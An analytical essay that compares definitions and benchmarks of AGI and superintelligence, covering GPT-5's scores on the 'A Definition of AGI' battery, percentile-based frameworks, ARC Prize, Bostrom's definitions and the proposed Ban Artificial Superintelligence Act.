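| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
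| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to new ones |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Pictures and sounds |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some fluency tests |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mainly perception and visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm, music |
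| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, using a mouse |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

(Fourati's total of 58 for GPT-5 is higher because he gives it 5 points for working memory.)

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights greatly affect GPT-5's total, which could be anywhere from 28.5% to 78.5% if each domain kept at least half its present weight and the rest could be redistributed freely. The paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable, but uses equal ones because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. Reasoning tests, for example, predict people's scores on other tests well, but they may not do the same for AI.

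Each domain can contribute at most 10 points, so an overall score of 100% requires full marks in every domain, whatever the weights. Below 100%, the caps limit how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics. It gets one point for each, and being faster still would not make up for its slow reactions to pictures. The objection that strengths can hide weaknesses therefore applies to GPT-5's overall score of 57%, but not to the AGI standard of 100%.

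An average can hide a serious weakness if people treat a score slightly below 100% as good enough. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could score 96% with no points for associative memory, which includes putting names to new faces and remembering a user's standing instructions. The paper gives a more extreme example, a system that scores 90% overall and zero for memory storage, and warns that a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. It therefore recommends publishing the full profile of scores, while Fourati would replace the average with a stricter one.

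### Who would score 100%?

*A Definition of AGI* sets its standard at what well-educated individuals can frequently do, "not a superhuman aggregate" of all their knowledge and skills. But its list of limitations says a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested dimensions, not just someone with a college degree. The pass marks show how far these two descriptions agree. Some of them use Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary school pupils take after college-level courses.

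| Part of the battery | What full marks require | Who would manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | The top AP grade in two of three sciences | Often about the top fifth of candidates in each exam |
| Calculus | Advanced AP problems and calculus with several variables | People who studied it and still remember it |
| Finding rules in patterns | The 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a puzzle test | One person in ten |
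| Speed | The average speed of a well-educated adult on ten tasks | Roughly half of such adults on any one task |
| Reading long documents | More than 55% on LongBench v2, and almost no invented facts | Slightly better readers than experts with 15 minutes, who scored 53.7% |
| Creating images | Simple pictures, complicated pictures and short videos | Nobody without tools |

Other pass marks are easier to reach. Full marks for visual reasoning require, among other results, a score above 80% on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9% on part of SPACE.

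In both descriptions, the pass marks are well below human records, so the standard is not a composite of the best human scores. The knowledge tests even allow for specialisation, since full marks require only two of five social sciences and two of four kinds of history.

They agree less well on how the abilities combine. Each ability may be common among well-educated people, but a full score requires one person to have all of them. The ten domains contain 47 separately scored parts. If each part required only the median performance of well-educated adults, and scores on every pair of parts had a correlation of 0.5, one such adult in 48 would pass them all. The true share could be quite different, because some parts are so easy that almost everyone would pass them (one question asks what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete) and others are so hard that few people would.

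A history graduate who remembers only school mathematics, for example, would get full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra, geometry and probability, and nothing for calculus. That is 5 points out of 10, so her total could not exceed 95%. She would lose another point on the videos, and the paper acknowledges that its image tests are not a direct analogue of human ability. A score of 100% therefore describes a composite of proficient scores rather than record ones.

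### The missing human score

*A Definition of AGI* reports no person's score on the whole battery, which makes GPT-5's 57% hard to interpret. If a typical graduate scored 85%, for instance, GPT-5 would have two thirds of a graduate's points, not 57% of them. Burnell and colleagues cite the paper as an example of earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, and object that these attempts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

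One published number looks as if it fills the gap. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, compare GPT-5 with a human value of 95.7. They did not get it by testing anyone:

1. They assumed that a person has an IQ-type score of 100 at age 20 both for reasoning about new problems and for accumulated knowledge. By age 60, reasoning has fallen to 88 and knowledge has risen to 105.
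2. They chose equations that settle close to those later values, at 87.68 and 104.52.
3. They combined the two as 100 + (87.68 + 104.52 − 200)/1.8166 = 95.7. The divisor allows for an assumed correlation of 0.65 between the two abilities.

The 95.7 is therefore an IQ-scale score slightly below the average of 100, not the percentage that people get on the battery. Jolakoski and colleagues applied the same formula to GPT-5's percentage scores in eight of the ten domains and got 51.9, or 54% of the human value. But 100 means an average person on the IQ scale and full marks on the percentage scale. They acknowledge this mismatch and describe the result as a calibration of their model, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. The result also depends on how they group the domains. Leaving out the two for long-term memory raises the 54% to 72%.

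There are also no published scores for newer models. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is now a poor guide to the leading models' abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on adapting to changed rules, an ability the paper relates to ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the human baseline on that benchmark. When AI Frontiers reposted Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new score.

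Filling in the table with the best recent result in each domain would produce a composite AI. AGI Society warns against this in judging the claims about Astra. The proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it.

### Human tests and machine abilities

A test that isolates one ability in people may measure several in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. The image version therefore tested the models' vision as well as their reasoning.

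Weak vision and hearing then lower the score in several domains. GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, 16 of them for handling pictures and sounds in the working memory, visual and auditory domains. It probably lost two more on the picture version of Raven's matrices. Equal weights can cause this double counting. It also affects people. A blind professor would lose at least the ten points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

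The rules about tools are more controversial. To test memory storage, an examiner might show the AI a phone number or a limerick, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then open a new session and ask it to repeat the item exactly. External tools must be off. In *A Definition of AGI*, "capability contortions" are ways a model uses a strength to cover a weakness, such as keeping a whole project in its working memory because it can't store long-term memories.

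Critics object that the line is arbitrary, because the test allowed GPT-5 to write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. They also argue that an AI made of several cooperating parts could be as capable as a person and still fail the test, because the rules assume a single self-contained mind.

This is a good reason not to treat a score below 100% as proof that a system isn't AGI. It is a weaker objection to using the battery for diagnosis, because someone who knows that an assistant relies on a long working memory can predict trouble on a job that lasts for weeks. Burnell and colleagues make the opposite choice and would test a system with its built-in tools. An assistant with a built-in notebook might do well on memory under their rules but score zero for storage under the battery's.

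### A percentile for each faculty

Burnell and colleagues' framework gives an AI a percentile relative to a human sample on each of ten faculties, but no total score. Because the scale is based on that sample, no human score would be missing. The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower standard than "well-educated".

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, the generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

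Burnell and colleagues don't have to weight the faculties because they don't compute a total score, but they still have to decide what counts as a faculty. They treat memory as one faculty, while *A Definition of AGI* divides it into two domains. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list and would measure it separately, since it depends partly on hardware. Evaluators also have to combine the tasks within each faculty, so a system that remembers facts well and events poorly could still score above the median on memory.

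They describe three profiles that an AI might have:

- It is below the sample's median on at least one faculty. They regard this as a sign of significant cognitive weaknesses.
- It is above the median on all ten, and so likely to do well in many real situations.
- It is at the 99th percentile on all ten, and can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

Most people are below the median on at least one of the ten faculties, which would count as a significant weakness in an AI under the framework. If every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Even with a correlation of 0.7, only about one in six would be.

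With a correlation of 0.5, the same model gives the share of people who reach higher levels, and the share whom an AI at exactly that level would match or beat on every faculty:

| Level on all ten faculties | People who reach it | People the AI matches or beats on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 11 | 9% |
| 90th percentile | About 1 in 600 | 60% |
| 99th percentile | About 1 in 100,000 | 93% |

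The first row shows why "matches half of the sample" is a misleading summary of the second profile. An AI at the median beats half of the sample on each faculty, but it beats only 9% on all ten. Another 9% beat it on all ten, and the remaining 82% are better on some faculties and worse on others. An AI with the third profile matches 93% of people on all ten, which may be close enough to "almost anyone", but the other 7% would outdo it on at least one. That profile is so rare that a sample of a few thousand people would probably include no one who has it.

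Burnell and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the third profile. They put it at the 99th percentile in the text, but in the caption to their illustration they describe the system as outperforming the sample maximum on every faculty. In a footnote, they call matching the maximum a "somewhat stronger test".

"Somewhat" understates the gap between the 99th percentile and the maximum in a large sample. On a normal curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean regardless of sample size. The expected maximum is 3.24 SDs above the mean in a sample of 1,000 people and 3.85 SDs above it in a sample of 10,000. An AI that reached the sample maximum on every faculty would match the composite human for that sample.

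Burnell and colleagues are right, though, that the uncertainty around a maximum is a problem. With 1,000 people, the 99th percentile varies by about 0.12 SDs from one sample to another, and the maximum by 0.35. With 10,000 people, the figures are 0.04 and 0.30, so testing more people makes the 99th percentile much more precise but the maximum only slightly more so. The 99th percentile is the more practical standard, as long as nobody describes it as the best human. The sample also represents the general adult population, so it would contain few leading specialists in any field, and Burnell and colleagues say such a result would need further scrutiny.

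### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind had already used percentiles in its 2023 Levels of AGI framework, which rated how well an AI performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. "Competent" meant at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and the top level meant outperforming everyone.

"Skilled adults" were adults who had the skill in question. For writing in English, they were adults literate and fluent in the language. The comparison group changed with the task. A machine at the 50th percentile on everything would have matched the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. No real person has this combination of abilities, because nobody has every skill.

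The framework softened this by requiring a competent AGI to reach its level on most cognitive tasks instead of all of them. In the model with ten faculties and a correlation of 0.5, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten. One person in eleven is therefore above it on all ten, but five in eleven are above it on most of them, meaning at least six. The 2026 framework is stricter in this respect, but it has the advantage of comparing the AI with the same people throughout. Researchers who followed it could check how many people in their sample have each profile.

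### Any skill a human can acquire

ARC Prize defines AGI by learning instead of existing ability. An AGI can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". There are no weights, because the word "any" rules out making up for one skill with another. But "a human" appears twice, once to set the list of skills and once to set the speed of learning, and it can mean at least three things:

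| Who "a human" is | What the AI must do | Which real people would pass |
|---|---|---|
| One typical person | Learn whatever that person could, at that person's speed | That person, and anyone who learns everything at least as fast |
| For each skill, a typical person among those who can learn it | Learn everything that anyone can learn, at an ordinary speed | Probably nobody |
| For each skill, the fastest learner | Learn everything that anyone can learn, at record speed | Almost certainly nobody |

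Taken literally, the second and third readings include physical skills such as riding a bicycle and playing the violin, which *A Definition of AGI* excludes by design.

ARC-AGI-3 follows the second reading, since its target speed on each level is that of the median person who finished the level. People failed more than half of their attempts at the public games, so a typical tester falls short of the standard even though it is based entirely on ordinary people's results.

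"Efficiently" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a player needs to understand a game. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median human finisher by that measure. People were far more efficient in terms of money, costing about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, compared with at least $171 for Astra's best run.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. This was wrong for the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

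ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world does not. This position is reasonable, but it makes it much easier to show that an AI fails the definition than that it meets it. An AI fails if there is even one skill that people can learn and it can't, but no finite set of games could show that it can learn everything people can.

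## Definitions that require an AI to beat every person

Definitions of superintelligence and some definitions of AGI require an AI to match or exceed the best human performance. Few specify whether the AI has to beat each person separately, the composite human, or humanity acting together, and nearly all allow exceptions.

### The wording

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition, which covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean typical people or the best ones, but his 1998 definition is clearer. It requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The best brains in physics and in music belong to different people, so the AI must greatly outperform a composite human who combines the best person's ability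 in each field.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, concerns AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the demand by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other signatories. They want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

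Todd lists two levels used by AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. At the first level, an AI is at least as good as "top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must also lead the best humans by at least twice their lead over the median professional. In chess, if the median professional were rated 2,500, Carlsen's lead would be 304 points and an ASI would need a rating of at least 3,412. Stockfish, at around 3,653, would pass. On a test with a maximum mark, the required score may be higher than the maximum. If the best human scores 95 out of 100 and the median professional 75, an ASI would need 135.

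Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, applies a similar standard to AGI itself. He asks whether a machine can do what the best minds in history, such as Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, have done. A memo from the North Dakota Legislature is vaguer, describing an AGI as able to "perform any intellectual task a human can", where "a human" could mean one particular person or anyone.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would impose criminal penalties based on such a definition. Their press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines a system as superintelligent if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

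| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, superintelligence | The composite human, by a wide margin | Allowed ("virtually all") |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The composite, or each person separately | Allowed ("essentially all") |
| AI Futures, expert level | A composite of top experts (a tie is enough) | Allowed ("virtually all") |
| AI Futures, ASI | The composite, by a wide margin | Allowed ("virtually all") |
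| Hassabis, AGI | A composite that includes the dead (a tie is enough) | None stated |
| The bill, first test | Unclear | Allowed ("most") |
| The bill, second test | Humanity acting together | Does not apply |

### What a 5% exception can do

If a definition allows no exceptions, beating each person on every task is the same as beating the composite human. This is no longer true if the definition uses words such as "virtually all". An AI might lose to each person on only a few tasks, but if those tasks differ from person to person, there could be someone who beats it on each task.

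Suppose there are 100 tasks and 25 specialists. Each specialist scores 95 on four tasks that no other specialist shares and 60 on the other 96. One AI, Steady, scores 90 on every task. Another, Spiky, scores 100 on 96 tasks and zero on the other four.

| | Steady | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it beats any given specialist | 96 | 96 |
| Tasks on which it beats the composite | 0 | 96 |
| Beats everyone, with no exceptions | No | No |
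| Beats each person, with exceptions on up to 5% of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Beats the composite, with exceptions on up to 5% of tasks | No | Yes |

Steady isn't the best at any task, but it "outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks" if we compare it with people one at a time. If we compare it with a composite of the best person at each task, it doesn't outperform the composite on any of them. The Statement's wording fits both readings, but it probably refers to the composite.

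Spiky passes on both readings, but only because the 5% allowance covers its four failures. If each job required 20 of the tasks, chosen at random, about 60% of jobs would include at least one task that Spiky can't do at all. An AI could therefore beat the best people at virtually all tasks and still be unable to do most jobs.

Whether an AI qualifies also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If each of Spiky's four failures were split into two narrower tasks, it would fail 8 of 104, or 7.7%, and would no longer qualify. A definition that uses "virtually all" without listing the tasks leaves whoever applies it to decide how to divide them.

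"Most" is a much weaker requirement, since 51 of the 100 tasks would be enough. A 2025 Senate bill on testing AI, reproduced on congress.wiki, instead refers to human-level ability "in virtually all domains", so two bills before the same Congress set quite different thresholds.

The meaning of "most" also has financial consequences for companies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages people earn. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft keep the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and requires a panel of experts to verify any such claim. The panel might have to decide which meaning of "most" applies.

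### A definition with prison sentences attached

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described its first test in more than one way. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold than their press release. The summary includes any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) omits the reference to domains and gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

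None of these versions specifies which humans the AI is compared with. The AI in the earlier example scored 85, 85 and 60, while Ana, Ben and Chi averaged 76.7, 76.7 and 60. The AI therefore beats the average person on two of the three tests, and it also beats each person individually on two. By either comparison, it is better than humans in most domains, so the ban would cover it. But if "human performance" means the best human score on each test, the AI exceeds it on none and would be legal.

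The test of whether an AI could disempower humanity doesn't require a profile of scores. The AI would face everyone together, including their governments, their armies and their ability to cut off the AI's electricity. An AI could beat every person on every cognitive test and still lack the means to overcome all of them together. Another AI could be mediocre at most subjects but dangerous because it is exceptionally good at hacking or biology.

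A third category may matter more in practice than either test. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. The sponsors wrote that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have.

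That conclusion is hard to avoid if the sponsors meant their statement literally. Testing for one dangerous ability is still much easier than comparing a system with everyone alive. But "greatly" is as vague as "most", and vagueness is a serious fault in a criminal law. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some people who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee at the time of that report.

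President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In those documents, the term covers even an ordinary chatbot, so none of the definitions above would apply.

### The objection that no person would pass

Nobody minds that people fall short of superintelligence. But when the composite human becomes the standard for AGI, as it does for Hassabis, there is a simple argument against it:

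1. People are general intelligences.
2. A correct definition of general intelligence must include the clear cases of it.
3. No person matches the composite human.
4. So matching the composite human is not the definition of general intelligence.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of the composite has to reject a premise.

The third premise is the safest, because different people hold the records in different fields. Few people would qualify even under a lower standard that allowed exceptions. In the earlier model with ten metrics and a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and about one in 23,000 reaches it on at least nine.

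Some researchers deny the first premise, including Alison Gopnik, who thinks general intelligence doesn't exist. According to Scientific American, part of her reasoning is that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but that same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. Her view is respectable, but it doesn't support using the composite to define general intelligence, because if she is right, there is no general intelligence to define.

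The second premise is more open to question. "Artificial general intelligence" is a technical term, so researchers can give it whatever meaning they find useful, even if its words ordinarily mean something else. A definition of "bird" that left out sparrows, by contrast, would be wrong because people already use the word for sparrows. The argument therefore can't show that the composite is a bad standard. It does show that nobody should call that standard "human-level" or cite an AI's failure to meet it as proof that the AI lacks general intelligence.

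### A different name for the standard

The simplest reply is to accept the argument and rename the standard. An AI that matches the best human at everything would then count as weak superintelligence, and one that far surpasses the best human at everything would count as strong superintelligence. This works for the definitions from Bostrom, the Statement and the bill, since none of them is meant to define general intelligence.

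AI systems are much better at some things than others. An AI that only just met the composite standard for AGI, by matching the human record in its weakest ability, would therefore probably be far above the record in most others.

This reply is less convincing as a claim that the composite defines the ability to replace a workforce. To replace an accounting firm's staff, an AI would have to do their work at an acceptable price, but it would not have to beat the best accountant in history. The median professional in each occupation is a better standard for that purpose, though it is still a composite, because no one belongs to every profession. A cognitive test also leaves out cost, reliability and physical work, so an AI could match the composite and still replace fewer people than expected.

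### What a person could have learned

Hassabis's standard suggests another reply. Einstein and Mozart had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so their achievements show what that kind of brain can do. An individual has mastered only a few skills but could have learned others. On this view, the full human range is the right measure of a general mind, and each person falls short of it only because they run out of time.

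The reply is wrong because a person who could have learned any one of these skills could not have learned all of them. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 50 years works 100,000 hours. If expertise in a field takes 10,000 hours, that is enough time to become an expert in ten fields. Mastering 500 specialised occupations would take 50 working lives, even if nobody ever forgot anything or got too old to learn.

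Even the first claim is doubtful at the highest level. Most people could learn to play the piano, but very few could have composed like Mozart, however early they started. Human brains share a general plan but differ in the details, and the records reflect those differences as well as training. A composite of the best minds in history therefore measures what the luckiest of billions of brains could do, each in its best field, which is beyond the potential of any single brain.

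A more modest version is still defensible. Researchers could give separate copies of an AI the same training in different fields and see whether each copy becomes competent. This tests the ability to learn any one skill, which people largely have, without requiring one mind to hold all the skills at once. One suggested compromise is to compare the AI on each task with a median person who has had a month's training in it. The resulting human profile would still be a composite, but of ordinary people after a short course, and researchers could measure it by training them.

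### Employers hire specialists

Todd's point that employers hire specialists leads to a third defence. Being better than a random person at law, medicine and engineering doesn't make a machine a rival to anyone who works in those fields. On this view, a definition of AGI that most people would meet isn't worth having, because the most important achievements come from the few people who are exceptionally good at something.

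This is a good reason to compare an AI translator with professional translators, but it doesn't justify requiring one system to beat everybody at once. If an AI matches specialists in 300 of 500 occupations, employers in those 300 can use it, however well it does in the other 200. Performance across all 500 matters only for claims about the whole economy, such as OpenAI's definition, which Todd takes to mean that an employer would prefer an AI for almost any job.

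Usefulness doesn't settle what intelligence is, either. A newly arrived immigrant who speaks none of the local language may be hard to employ, but nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. Todd prefers to stop arguing about the term and track particular abilities that could have large effects, such as automating AI research or the production of chips and solar panels. An AI could reach several of these milestones long before it matched the composite human.

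### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use the objection to say that AGI is already here. They argue that no individual excels at everything, so general intelligence can't require it, in people or in machines. They conclude that current AI qualifies once that requirement and others like it are dropped. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that, by reasonable standards, there are "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

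They start from the premise that people have general intelligence. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on the article, quotes their reason for setting the opposite view aside, which is that it is too disconnected from most discussion of AI. They then look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers:

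- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had met the first two tiers by early 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced later that year is at least a candidate for the third. Very few people have won an olympiad medal, so reaching the expert tier can't be a requirement for general intelligence either, though it can still be evidence of it.

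If losing to some specialist at something ruled out general intelligence, nobody would have it, so the argument is right to reject that requirement. But it doesn't follow that a system with very serious weaknesses has general intelligence, and most of the disagreement is about whether such a system does.

Todd, writing in early 2026, accepts that AI was superhuman at some things but points out that it was worse than almost all humans at others. His examples include managing a project for more than a couple of days, learning from experience over longer than about a week, and running a vending machine when someone is trying to cheat it. It is normal for a person not to be the best at everything, but someone who wins olympiad medals would not normally be near the bottom at several everyday tasks.

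This also weakens the evidence from the tiers. Johnson writes that the tiers follow how we judge general intelligence in people. But an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person, because people who can do such mathematics can nearly always also remember what happened last week and organise a trip.

Chen and colleagues could answer that some people also have severe weaknesses. Someone with profound amnesia can't learn from last week either, and few would say that she has lost her general intelligence. Scientific American notes that human abilities are also uneven, but we don't notice because we have made ourselves the standard. This answer is fair for any one weakness, but weaker for a long list of them. The current length of the list matters more than the definition. Since Todd wrote, a team of AI agents has built a working operating system in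 eight days, so the list is probably shorter now.

A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could have general intelligence in the loose sense that people do but fall short of AGI, which many researchers use to mean a machine that can do nearly everything skilled people can. If so, Chen and colleagues could be right about general intelligence and Todd could be right about AGI.

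Both sides also worry about the effect of the word "AGI". Todd thinks that announcing AGI too early makes it sound less important than it is, because people will wonder why so little has changed. Chen and colleagues complain about sceptics who find a new requirement each time AI meets the last one. Neither concern is evidence about what AI can do. Chen and colleagues' complaint is justified against people who raised the standard after AI had met it, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, who in 1998 was already comparing machines with the best human brains in every field.
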